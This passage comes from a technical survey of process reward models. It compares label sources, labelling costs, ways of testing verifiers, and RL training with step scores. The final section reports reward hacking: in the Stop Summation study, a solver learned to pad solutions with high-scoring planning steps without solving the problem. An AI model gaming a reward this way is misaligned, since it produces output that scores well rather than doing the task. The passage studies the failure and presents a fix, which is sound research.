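Rollouts, a stronger model and people can all label the steps of a solution. In January 2025, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the three sources by training a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each. (They are the Qwen team at Alibaba, a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built GPRM.)

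### One comparison of three label sources

The first two PRMs were trained on the same 860,000 solutions, all generated by Qwen mathematics models. The first used hard labels from eight rollouts per step. For the second, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked each solution for the first wrong step, a method usually called LLM-as-a-judge. The third PRM was trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K.

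| Measure | Rollouts | 72B judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on GSM8K | 74.0 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| F1 on MATH | 47.3 | 49.5 | 62.6 |
| F1 on OlympiadBench | 19.4 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
| F1 on Omni-MATH | 19.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
| Average *ProcessBench* F1 | 40.1 | 46.5 | 56.5 |
| Right answers, best of 8 | 65.9% | 65.3% | 64.9% |

The order reverses in the last row, partly because best-of-8 counts only final answers, so a verifier scores lower when it rejects a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. None of the three verifiers did better than majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

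Human labels helped most on hard problems, even though PRM800K covers only MATH. The other two PRMs made opposite mistakes on these problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on rollouts passed only 41.3% of the error-free solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels passed 97.1% but found only 24.7% of the first errors. More rollout data did not help. A larger run used at least three times as much data, with six to eight labelled solutions for each of about 500,000 problems, and the average F1 was 40.2.

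The first two PRMs differed only in their labels, so the 6.4-point gap is good evidence that the judge's labels were better for finding errors. The comparison with human labels is much less controlled. PRM800K has different problems, a different solver and fewer samples, and its collectors favoured convincing wrong solutions, which probably made each label more informative. The sample counts may not be comparable either, since Lightman and colleagues described PRM800K as 75,000 solutions. The benchmarks are also somewhat biased, with *ProcessBench* favouring the third PRM because people labelled it too, and Best-of-8 favouring the other two because a Qwen model wrote the answers.

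Yang and colleagues' August 2026 survey still cites this comparison as evidence that generated labels can lag behind those from people and judges. The comparison may be weaker evidence about newer verifiers, because all three PRMs output a score without writing out a check. TIPS does write one, and it reached 85.2 with only 3,200 outcome labels.

### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues then combined the rollouts with the judge through consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if both place the first error at the same step or neither finds one. In the flawed baker solution, the judge would probably mark "4 × 12 = 50" as the first error. If all eight rollouts from that line fail, they agree with the judge and the filter keeps the solution. If one rollout corrects the 50 to 48, the hard label marks the line as correct, so the filter drops the solution.

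The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on that 40% did much better on *ProcessBench* than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy barely changed. The filter reduced the training data needed but not the labelling, because the team had to label every solution twice before discarding most of them. On this evidence alone, a developer with a good judge has little reason to add rollouts.

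The team's released PRMs are stronger evidence for combining the two sources. Trained with filtered labels on the larger dataset, they scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The judge scores only 61.2 when prompted to find errors, so a verifier trained this way can outperform its teacher. But the rise to 73.5 is far larger than any gain from filtering in the smaller experiment, so the additional data probably mattered too.

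Filtering also affected which kind of rollout label worked best. Hard and soft labels performed about equally well on 3 million unfiltered samples, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that remained after filtering. Zhang and colleagues argue that soft labels make right and wrong steps harder to tell apart, because a correct step gets less than 1 whenever the rest of the problem is difficult. The most lenient cutoff for hard labels, which Math-Shepherd also used, worked best. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better for OmegaPRM, but they had no judge to remove the wrong steps that hard labels marked as correct.

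### Three ways to use a stronger model

A teacher can also write out the reasoning behind its labels, and the student can learn to imitate it. In ThinkPRM, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, used human labels to decide which of the teacher's checks to trust:

1. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model trained to reason at length, checks each step of a PRM800K solution in writing.
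2. The researchers keep a check only if every verdict matches the human label and the text is at most 4,096 tokens long.
3. The student trains on 1,000 of these checks, which cover about 8,000 steps.

The 14-billion-parameter student scored up to 8 points higher on *ProcessBench* than a PRM built on the same model and trained on all 712,000 human labels. The paper's F1 appears to measure a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, so its scores (87.3 on OlympiadBench, for example) are not comparable with those in the table above. The student also did better outside mathematics, by 8% on 86 physics questions and 4.5% on 200 coding problems.

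Some of the gain came from learning to finish the check. Before training, the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave no usable verdict on 51.4% of the OlympiadBench solutions because it looped, ran out of space or ignored the required format. After training, this fell to 1.4%.

The total of 8,000 also slightly understates how many human labels Khalifa and colleagues needed, because they used labels for the checks they rejected as well. When they filtered without these labels, keeping every check whose last verdict matched the final answer, they got 128,000 checks rather than 65,000, but the resulting verifier was substantially worse at guiding a search. They suggest using rollout labels where no human labels exist, but did not test this.

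Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, do without human step labels. They start from the 7,500 training problems in MATH and their reference answers, and generate between 32 and 128 rollouts per step, with the most for the hardest problems. A step counts as right if

success rate after the step / success rate before it ≥ 0.8.

A step that lowers the success rate from 0.60 to 0.54 passes, with a ratio of 0.9. One that lowers it to 0.30 fails, although it would probably count as correct under ordinary hard labels. The second mistake in the flawed baker solution passes, as it does with ordinary rollout labels.

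The teacher, QwQ-32B, then analyses each step and writes a short program to check it. The researchers run the program and show the teacher the output before it gives a verdict. They discard any solution where the teacher and the rollouts disagree on any step, which removes about 51% of the data and leaves 23,000 examples. For the baker's second line, a program would calculate 50 − 6 = 44, so the teacher would probably reject the line and the researchers would discard the solution. Zhao and colleagues report that when GenPRM checks each step several times, its 1.5-billion-parameter version beats GPT-4o's score of 61.9 on *ProcessBench*, and its 7-billion-parameter version beats the 78.3 scored by the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM.

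In *AURORA* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), several models write the solutions, and another model splits them into steps by meaning. A strong judge that sees the reference answer then labels each step several times under each of several prompts. The final label is the average of the majority verdicts from each prompt, so a step gets 0.75 if three of four prompts favour "right". The resulting verifier, Universal-PRM-7B, can also read the reference answer, which is useful during training but not when a solver faces a new problem. Tan and colleagues report better results on *ProcessBench* and on their own benchmark of long solutions. Voting does not remove a mistake that the judge makes under every prompt. Seeing "84" might also make the judge more willing to accept the flawed baker solution.

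### What limits a teacher

A student model usually performs worse than its teacher. The Qwen judge scored 61.2, but the PRM trained on its labels alone scored 46.5. Consensus filtering produced a PRM that outscored the judge, with the help of reference answers that the judge did not have. Filtering is less likely to work on problems that neither the teacher nor the completer can solve, since their labels will often disagree or both be wrong. This limit matters most to developers of the strongest models, who have no stronger model to use as a teacher.

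Teachers also have biases. The Qwen judge seldom rejected a correct solution but missed many errors, and its student did the same. The judge was also checking solutions from its own model family, and Lu and colleagues found that verifiers in general are weak at this. The prompt's wording can matter as much as the choice of model. On OlympiadBench, Khalifa and colleagues measured an F1 of 65.4 when they asked QwQ-32B-Preview for the first bad step, and 40.1 when they asked for a verdict on every step. Anyone labelling with a teacher should therefore first try several prompts on a small human-labelled set.

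Commercial providers often forbid customers from using model outputs to train competing models, so a developer needs to read the current terms before collecting labels. ThinkPRM and GenPRM used teachers with open weights, whose licences may still set conditions. Both projects' students also started from models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which makes DeepSeek-R1 a second teacher in each case.

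### Agreement among different models

If the aim is only to choose a final answer, several models can solve the problem independently and vote. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, July 2026) tested this with Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solved each problem once. The jury and four trained verifiers then chose among the same 12 answers from Qwen3-235B.

| Method of choosing | MATH (500 problems) | AIME 2024 (30) | GPQA science questions (198) |
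|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the 12 answers | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| The Qwen team's 72B PRM | 94.6% | 50.0% | 32.3% |
| AceMath-72B, an ORM | 95.6% | 56.7% | 30.3% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6% | 33.3% | 26.8% |
| Jury of four models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% |

The jury did at least as well as every trained verifier, though its leads over AceMath on MATH and over the Qwen PRM on GPQA could be due to chance. Its members are newer and mostly much larger than the verifiers, so part of its advantage may come from their being better at solving problems. Using different models does seem to help. A panel of different models beat repeated samples from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024 when panel size and the members' accuracy were held equal.

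A jury fails when all its members make the same mistake. Liu estimates how often a jury of *M* models does so as

*s*^*M* × (chance that all *M* models are wrong),

where *s* is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that the others also tend to give. Suppose all four models are wrong on 20% of problems and *s* is 0.6. The jury then agrees unanimously on a wrong answer for 0.6⁴ × 0.2, or about 2.6%, of problems. In the experiments, a unanimous jury was right 99.5% of the time on MATH but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, where the models shared some textbook habits, such as giving a quantity in its usual unit when the question wanted another.

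The jury produces no step labels, so it can't replace a PRM for guided search or finding errors, but it could help train one. Liu found that a solver trained on its peers' majority answers gained most of what it would have gained from correct answers. At least in mathematics, unanimous answers might serve as reference answers for rollouts when no correct answers are available. A jury could also vote on each subquestion, although Liu did not test this.

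### Labels from formal proof tools

A program that checks logic can label steps without people or a stronger model. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called FoVer. Small models write solutions in formal notation, then Z3 checks each step in logic puzzles and Isabelle checks each step in proofs of answers to grade-school word problems.

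Suppose the premises are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C". A solution first concludes B from A and "A implies B". It then concludes C from B and "A implies B". For each step, Z3 looks for a case where the cited premises are true and the conclusion is false. It finds none for the first step, so that step is valid. It finds one for the second, because the solution cited "A implies B" instead of "B implies C". C does follow from all the premises, so checking only the conclusion would have missed the mistake.

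Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps, half of which contained errors, trained PRMs on them, and tested the PRMs on ordinary prose. On *ProcessBench*, the chance that a right step scored above a wrong one rose from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy at choosing among seven answers rose less, from 64.8% to 66.2% on four mathematics benchmarks. With the newer Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%.

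The labels are accurate about the formal text, but few kinds of reasoning are easy to write in formal language. The word problems were all at the level of GSM8K, and logic problems that required assumptions, such as proofs by contradiction, were left out. Training on exact proofs can also make a verifier too strict. In one case, the score fell to 0.68 when a solution harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44. LeanPRM, described earlier, extends the approach to harder mathematics but needs a teacher to write the proofs.

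A PRM trained on checked labels is still a learned model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a solver can exploit any PRM because it is learned, whereas a program that checks each step directly does not have to predict anything. So if the solver already works in a formal language, it is usually better to run the checker on its steps than to train a PRM to imitate the checker.

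### What 100,000 step labels might cost

The estimate below assumes 10,000 solutions of ten steps each, with 60 tokens per step. Rolling out eight times from every step takes 21,600 tokens per solution, which is close to the 21,626 that AutoPSV measured on MATH. ThinkPRM's selected checks averaged 1,037 tokens per solution, but untrained reasoning models often wrote 7,000 to 8,000, so the estimate gives a range for the teacher. Kamoi and colleagues report that Isabelle takes about three seconds per step. The estimate also assumes that a person needs one minute per step.

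The prices are round numbers for illustration, not market quotes, and anyone planning a project should substitute current ones.

| Source | Work | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person per step | 1,667 hours | $50 per hour | $83,000 |
| Three people per step | 5,000 hours | $50 per hour | $250,000 |
| Eight rollouts per step from a small model | 216 million tokens | $0.20 per million | $43 |
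| One teacher check per solution | 10 to 80 million tokens | $10 per million | $100 to $800 |
| Isabelle | 83 processor-hours | $0.05 per hour | $4 |

The table excludes the costs of generating solutions, processing prompts, failed attempts and staff time to build the system. Discarding labels also raises the totals. If a consensus filter keeps 40% of steps, a developer would have to label 250,000 steps with both rollouts and the teacher to end up with 100,000, at a cost of about $360 to $2,100. If three people label each step and 30% of the solutions are discarded because the annotators disagree, as in *ProcessBench*, the human labeling cost rises to about $357,000. Olympiad problems could easily take ten minutes per step, which would multiply the human labeling costs by ten.

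Human annotation remains far more expensive under any plausible prices. Even a teacher that writes 8,000 tokens per solution costs about a hundredth as much as one annotator here. It is less certain whether rollouts or a teacher would be cheaper. A teacher's check uses between about a third and a twentieth as many tokens as the rollouts, so the teacher is cheaper unless its tokens cost roughly 3 to 20 times as much as the completer's. GenPRM's 32 to 128 rollouts per step would cost between $170 and $690.

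Cost per label can mislead, because methods need very different numbers of labels. At one minute each, ThinkPRM's 8,000 human labels would take 133 hours and cost about $6,700. Many projects could afford that, so a small human-labelled set is more practical than the table suggests.

### What human labels add

Human labels give a standard that the models did not produce. A rollout label depends on which partial solutions the completer can finish, and a teacher's label depends on which errors the teacher notices. If the solver, completer and teacher all misread a problem in the same way, the rollout and teacher labels may agree, but a person who reads the problem correctly will mark the error.

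This matters more for agents, because a final answer may not show whether an action was reasonable. *TOOLCOMP* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 485 tasks that require several tools, such as web search and Python. Annotators marked each step right or wrong and rewrote the wrong ones before the model continued. The researchers then tested whether other models preferred the person's version of a step to the faulty original. The best, o1-preview, did so 80.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models would surely do better, but the researchers could measure the gap only because they had human corrections to compare against.

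Human annotators also make mistakes and disagree. *ProcessBench* discarded some solutions for lack of agreement. These were probably among the harder ones to judge, so the remaining labels make human judgment of such mathematics look more certain than it is. On the most difficult problems, an annotator may be unable to follow the solution. Labels also depend on the written guidelines, because two careful annotators can disagree about whether a correct but unexplained step is an error.

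These objections are reasons not to have people write all the labels, but they don't make a model's agreement with itself a better standard. Disagreement between annotators is at least visible, and it can show which steps need a clearer rule or an expert. When solutions are too hard for people to check unaided, they can assess the flaws a model reports, as the experts did for DeepSeekMath-V2, but this doesn't reveal flaws the model never reports.

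*TOOLCOMP* used people to label the test and a language model to label the training data, which seems a sensible division of work. PRMs trained on the generated labels picked a successful attempt 19% more often than ORMs when the solver was untuned, and 11% more often when it was fine-tuned. To find mistakes in the test, annotators reviewed a task again when four leading models all disagreed with its reference answer. This probably caught real errors, but it made the human-labelled test slightly less independent of the models.

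| Source | Better choice when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| People | The labels are for a test set, for a few thousand filtering examples, or for tasks where the final answer does not settle what a good step is | Cost, and solutions that annotators cannot follow |
| Rollouts | Reference answers exist, the completer usually solves the problems, and the verifier will mainly choose among solutions | Wrong labels on hard problems and for mistakes that cancel out |
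| A teacher | A clearly stronger model is available, preferably from another family, and its terms allow training on its outputs | Errors that the teacher consistently misses |
| Rollouts and a teacher with consensus filtering | Solutions are plentiful and the verifier has to locate errors | The filter may remove many of the hardest and most informative cases |
| A jury of different models | The task is to choose a final answer, or to supply missing reference answers | Shared misconceptions, and no step labels |
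| Formal proof tools | The steps are already formal, or easy to translate reliably | Narrow coverage and excessive strictness |

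## Testing a step verifier before relying on it

Developers often test a verifier only by best-of-N, counting how often the solution it picks has the right final answer. This test needs no step labels, and it measures the right thing if the verifier will only be used to choose answers. But it shows much less about whether the verifier can find a wrong step.

### What best-of-N misses

Suppose the solver writes the flawed baker solution, which makes two mistakes but still ends at the correct answer, 84 dollars. It also writes "4 × 12 = 50, 50 − 6 = 44, 88 dollars", which makes only one mistake. An accurate verifier may well rank the second solution higher and get no credit, while a verifier that misses both mistakes in the first gets full credit.

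Zhang and colleagues at Qwen measured how often each PRM found such mistakes in the 521 *ProcessBench* solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The last column of the table gives each PRM's rate across all 521 cases, calculated from the published rates for each dataset.

| PRM | Right answers, best of 8 | Errors found, average of four datasets | Errors found, all cases pooled |
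|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 64.2% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| Skywork, 7B | 64.8% | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| Human labels (PRM800K), 7B | 64.9% | 38.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen's filtered labels, 7B | 67.6% | 53.9% | 55.7% |
| Qwen's filtered labels, 72B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Math-Shepherd's PRM and the PRM trained on human labels score less than a point apart on best-of-8, but the one trained on human labels finds more than twice as many of these errors. The published average weights each dataset equally, although GSM8K supplies only seven of the cases. Skywork's PRM found four of those seven, which raised its average well above the share it found across all cases.

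Qwen's filtered PRMs lead on both tests, so the two don't always conflict. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter ORM also did well at best-of-N, picking right answers 68.9% of the time, more often than the filtered 7B PRM. But when the researchers had it score partial solutions to locate errors, its *ProcessBench* F1 was 38.9, compared with 73.5 for that PRM.

It is also a warning sign if a PRM often gives its lowest score to the final step, which a developer can check without any labels. Four PRMs (Math-Shepherd's, Skywork's 7B model and two implicit PRMs) did so in more than 40% of solutions, compared with the 17% expected for six-step solutions if every position were equally likely. The final step usually states the answer, so these PRMs' scores probably depended more on the answer than on the reasoning.

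Best-of-N results also depend on the solver and the number of samples. Qwen's filtered 7B PRM beat majority voting by 1.4 points with a 7B solver but trailed it by 0.3 points with a 72B solver. The PRM also trailed majority voting by 0.2 points with 64 samples from the 7B solver, though on a different set of benchmarks.

A fuller test could go in this order, starting with the parts that need no new labels:

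1. Run best-of-N with the intended solver and number of samples, and compare the result with majority voting.
2. Choose a rule for combining step scores on problems set aside for that purpose.
3. Measure how well the verifier finds first errors, on both established benchmarks and recent problems.
4. Mark a small sample of the solver's own solutions by hand, because benchmarks contain other models' mistakes.
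5. Test the verifier on every other kind of task it will judge.
6. Check whether the errors it misplaces are too early or too late.

### Combining step scores

Best-of-N needs one score per solution. A developer can use the product of the step scores, their minimum, or the last step's score alone. The appropriate rule depends on where the training labels came from.

A PRM trained on labels from people or a teacher estimates the chance that each step is right. One wrong step makes the reasoning wrong, so the minimum and the product of the step scores are both reasonable scores for the whole solution. A PRM trained on rollout labels estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Its last score already accounts for the earlier steps, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty more than once. On a hard problem, scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 multiply to 0.27, even though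 the PRM's estimate after the last step is a 90% chance that the solution is right.

These are invented scores for the flawed baker solution:

| What the score estimates | 4 × 12 = 50 | 50 − 6 = 42 | 42 × 2 = 84 | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the step is right | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.0045 | 0.90 |
| Chance of reaching 84 dollars | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 |

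In the first row, the last score hides both mistakes. In the second, it correctly predicts a right answer but gives no warning about the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last score for PRMs trained on rollouts, but concede that this departs from the purpose of a PRM.

Their results support the recommendation only weakly. When they trained a PRM on Math-Shepherd's labels, it picked right answers 65.4% of the time using the last score, 64.9% using the minimum and 64.3% using the product. For the PRM trained on human labels, the figures were 64.7%, 65.6% and 64.9%. Math-Shepherd's own published PRM did slightly better with the minimum than with the last score, contrary to the recommendation. The choice mattered more for the two implicit PRMs, which did about four points worse with the last score than with the minimum. Trying all three methods takes almost no extra work once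 the verifier has scored the steps, so a developer should test them rather than rely on theory.

### Finding first errors in old and new problems

The next test is whether the verifier can locate the first wrong step, and *ProcessBench* is still the usual place to start. On this benchmark, o1-mini scored 87.9 and TIPS scored 85.2. In recent tests using only a prompt, Fan and colleagues measured 79.4 for GPT-5.4 and 79.3 for Claude Opus 4.7. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported 75.8 for the 14-billion-parameter version of GPRM.

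Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, decided against using *ProcessBench*. They argue that modern models have effectively saturated two of its four datasets, and that a verifier may have been trained on any of the problems, since all come from public test sets. A verifier that has memorized a problem's solution can spot a deviation from it without checking the reasoning.

The concern about contamination is stronger than the one about saturation. Models now solve nearly all the GSM8K problems, but finding errors in solutions to them is a different task, on which GPT-5.4 scores 89.8. It is hard to tell how much higher scores could go, because the labels are uncertain. Zheng and colleagues report that the first three annotators all agreed on only 66.7% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones.

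Some contamination is easy to prevent. The Qwen team removed test problems from PRM800K before training on it. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes every model trained on PRM800K from its results on PRMBench, because that benchmark's solutions come from PRM800K. Outsiders cannot check a commercial model's training data, so the best safeguard for those models is to use problems published after training ended.

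*Hard2Verify* was built for this purpose. It contains 1,860 human-labeled steps from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to olympiad problems from 2024 or later. More than three-quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, so a memorized final answer is of little use. The table compares F1 scores for finding the first error on both benchmarks.

| Verifier | *ProcessBench* | *Hard2Verify* |
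|---|---|---|
| Qwen's filtered PRM, 72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 74.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen's filtered PRM, 7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, prompted | 58.0 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 scored 69.7 on the same *Hard2Verify* task. The weaker verifiers failed mainly by approving nearly every step. These drops don't measure contamination alone, because the newer problems are harder and their solutions average about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 760 for the olympiad problems in *ProcessBench*. *Hard2Verify* is also stricter, since it counts a true but poorly justified step as wrong. Its problems have been public for more than a year, so newer models may have trained on them too.

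A verifier that writes out its checks can also give different results each time it runs. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B three times on *Hard2Verify* with the same prompt, which asked it to find every wrong step, and it scored 60.7, 58.0 and 49.3. Three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored between 67.3 and 69.3 working separately, but 82.3 together after discussing their findings. A developer should therefore repeat the test, using the same prompt and number of checks as in the finished system.

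### Marking a small sample by hand

A benchmark score may not carry over to the developer's own solver, so the next test uses that solver's solutions. It doesn't take many labels. For an agreement rate *p* measured on *n* independent steps, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Math-Shepherd reports 86% agreement in a hand check of 160 steps. The margin of error is 5.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 81% and 91%. That is precise enough to rule out a poor verifier, but not to rank two verifiers that differ by three points. Halving the margin would take 640 steps. The real margin is wider because steps from the same solution tend to be right or wrong together. Marking a few steps in each of many solutions reduces this effect, as long as the annotator reads each whole solution first.

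A verifier that approves nearly every step can still have high overall agreement, so it is better to report separately how many wrong steps it catches and how many right steps it passes.

The sample should contain randomly chosen solutions to the problems the verifier will face, grouped by difficulty and by whether the final answer is right. Zheng and colleagues used equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, and balanced the sample so that neither the strongest nor the weakest solvers dominated it.

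The sample should include extra solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps, because judging their steps gives a different verdict from judging their answers. These solutions can be rare. At GSM8K's rate of 3.5%, 100 solutions with right answers would contain only three or four. A separate model can flag solutions that are likely to be flawed, and the annotator then marks many of those and some of the others.

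Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 solutions with right answers. The annotator marks 50 flagged and 50 unflagged solutions, and finds 30 flawed among the flagged and one among the unflagged. Each flagged solution in the sample represents two in the full set, and each unflagged one represents 18. The estimated number of flawed solutions is therefore 30 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 78, or 7.8%, although 31% of the sample was flawed.

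The same weights apply to the verifier's results. If it catches 24 of the 30 flawed solutions in the flagged group and misses the one in the unflagged group, its raw rate is 24 out of 31, or 77%. Its weighted rate is 48 out of 78, or 62%. The weighted estimate is rough because a single unflagged solution accounts for 18 of the 78. Marking more unflagged solutions would improve it most.

### Testing outside mathematics

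Success in mathematics is weak evidence that a verifier can judge an agent's actions. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, built a test for this, with 200 tasks that involve answering factual questions, researching on the web, calling software tools or serving customers under a set of rules. Five models attempted each task, and people labelled all 8,509 steps in the 1,000 attempts:

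- +1 for a correct step that makes progress
- 0 for a reasonable step that achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that fails to load
- −1 for a wrong or harmful step, such as accepting a customer's claim without looking it up

After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated part of the task. This suits agents better than marking every step after the first error as wrong, because an agent can recover and then do useful work.

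Two experts labelled each attempt independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.767, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them. When a separate group labelled 100 attempts without the suggestions, 84.1% of their labels matched the originals. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions mostly made the work easier. The lower agreement could also mean that the suggestions influenced the original labels somewhat, so in a small audit it is safer to hide all model judgments until the annotator has finished.

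The benchmark measures the share of steps labelled correctly and the share of attempts in which the verifier either finds the first error or correctly reports none. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, scored 81.6% on the first measure and 65.8% on the second. The second measure matters because weak agents sometimes give up early and so make fewer wrong steps, even though they fail the task. But it is a plain accuracy, so a verifier that approves every step is still counted as correct on every flawless attempt.

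Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and the models often marked them +1. A search's usefulness may become clear only several steps later, when the agent uses or ignores what it found. A developer who trains on these mistaken +1 labels could reward agents for busywork.

Some skill does transfer from mathematics. GPRM, trained on mathematical solutions, located the first error in 54.0% of the attempts in another agent test, Agent Error Bench, compared with 45.0% for the best method built on GPT-4.1. Verifiers can also differ in the kind of mistakes they make. *LSR-Ben* (2026) found that, on logic and science problems, prompted language models were more likely than PRMs to flag errors that weren't there and less likely to miss real ones.

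### Where an error starts and where it becomes visible

All these tests assume that a verifier which rejects a step has found the source of the problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, question this assumption. Take again the misreading in which 6 rolls burn on every tray:

1. Each tray loses 6 rolls.
2. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 burnt rolls.
3. The baker has 48 − 24 = 24 rolls left.

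The error starts at line 1, but that line sounds plausible, so a verifier that reads the lines in order might accept it and flag an error only at line 3, when so few rolls remain.

The PRO method needs no training. It checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it gives a sound basis for the next one. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits that step and the next into smaller pieces and checks them again. It then lists up to five possible sources of the error, rewrites each one and tests whether the inconsistency disappears. A language model uses the results to choose the most likely source.

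The paper proves that checking in both directions can expose a problem earlier than checking forwards alone, and that no rule using only the forward checks can always find this earlier point. The proof doesn't show that the error started there. If a correct step fails to support the next one, the fault may well lie in the later step.

The experiments are more informative. The comparison below is with GoV, a method that only checks forwards.

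| Test and model | First errors found, GoV | First errors found, PRO | Flawless solutions passed, GoV | Flawless solutions passed, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K part of *ProcessBench*, Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1% | 68.1% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| GSM8K part of *ProcessBench*, Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% | 76.8% | 97.4% | 90.7% |
| Medical reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B | 27.6% | 40.0% | 81.8% | 71.1% |

PRO finds more errors in two of the three rows, but it also rejects more flawless solutions. In a controlled arithmetic task, it did better relative to GoV as the reasoning got longer. PRO trailed by one point on the smallest problems (98.4% against 99.4%) and led by about ten on the largest (56.5% against 46.6%). This fits the idea that errors have more steps to spread through in longer solutions. However, the researchers inserted the errors in this task and the medical one, and errors that models make naturally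 may behave differently.

Later steps can also show that an apparent error was harmless. In an analysis of GPRM, Zhang and colleagues found that letting the verifier read the rest of the solution cut the share of misplaced first errors from 37.6% to 15.7%. They attribute most of the reduction to exploratory steps that looked wrong until the solver used them.

In a hand audit, annotators can mark both where an error starts and where it first becomes visible. A verifier that usually flags only the visible error is still useful for rejecting solutions, but a solver that restarts from just before the flagged step will keep the original mistake. Verifiers that use later steps to judge earlier ones need another check, because a correct final answer could make them more likely to accept flawed steps. A developer can test for this by running them on flawed solutions with correct answers, once in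 full and once without the last line.

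## Training the solver on generated step scores

Scoring steps to train a solver is harder than scoring a fixed set of solutions, because the solver changes in response to the scores. If a verifier overrates a kind of bad step that appears in one solution in a thousand, the error barely affects the verifier's benchmark score. But reinforcement learning trains the solver to produce more of whatever scores well, so that kind of step can soon appear in most of its solutions.

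### Why adding up step scores fails

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually compares a group of solutions to the same problem, and a reward for the final answer alone gives every token in a solution the same credit. Step scores make it possible to credit each step differently. The standard method adds a step's own score to all the later ones, since an early step affects what follows:

return at step *t* = *r*ₜ + *γ* *r*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*² *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

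Here *r* is a step's score, and *γ* is a discount factor of at most 1. When *γ* is below 1, distant scores count for less. The example below uses *γ* = 1 and a verifier that gives good steps positive scores and bad steps negative ones. It omits the comparison with other solutions in the group.

| Step | Score | Return, scores added | Return, worst step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan: count the rolls, subtract the burnt ones, multiply by the price | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
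| 4 × 12 = 50 rolls, so 44 are left | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 44 × 2 = 88 dollars | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

When training sums the step scores, the plan gets a positive return even though the solution goes wrong immediately afterwards. Two more planning sentences at 0.8 each would raise the first return from 0.6 to 2.2 without correcting the error. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this a structural bias, because a few high-scoring steps can offset wrong ones.

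In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute reward hacking with PRMs mainly to adding up the step scores. In one of their training examples, which had three planning steps followed by six solution steps, adding the scores made the planning steps more probable and the incorrect solution steps less probable. The solver learned to plan without solving the problem. Training collapsed after 25 updates, and by the 80th, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

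### Scoring a solution by its worst step

To fix this, Cheng and colleagues propose PURE, which values a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Every return up to and including that step equals the lowest score, and every later return is zero. In the last column of the table, the plan now gets −0.6, and extra planning sentences cannot raise it. The return also stays within the range of a single step's score, however long the solution is.

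PURE needs only one change to ordinary training code, which is to replace each score *r*ᵢ with

*r*ᵢ × e^(−*r*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(−*r*ⱼ/*T*).

The fraction is a weight that grows as the score falls. With *T* = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the scores 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4 become almost exactly 0, −0.6 and 0. Adding these up gives the returns in the last column.

The table below shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. In the last column, the solver had step scores on every problem and answer checks on a tenth of them, about 800 problems.

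| Solver | Before training | Answer checks only | Step scores only | Step scores and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
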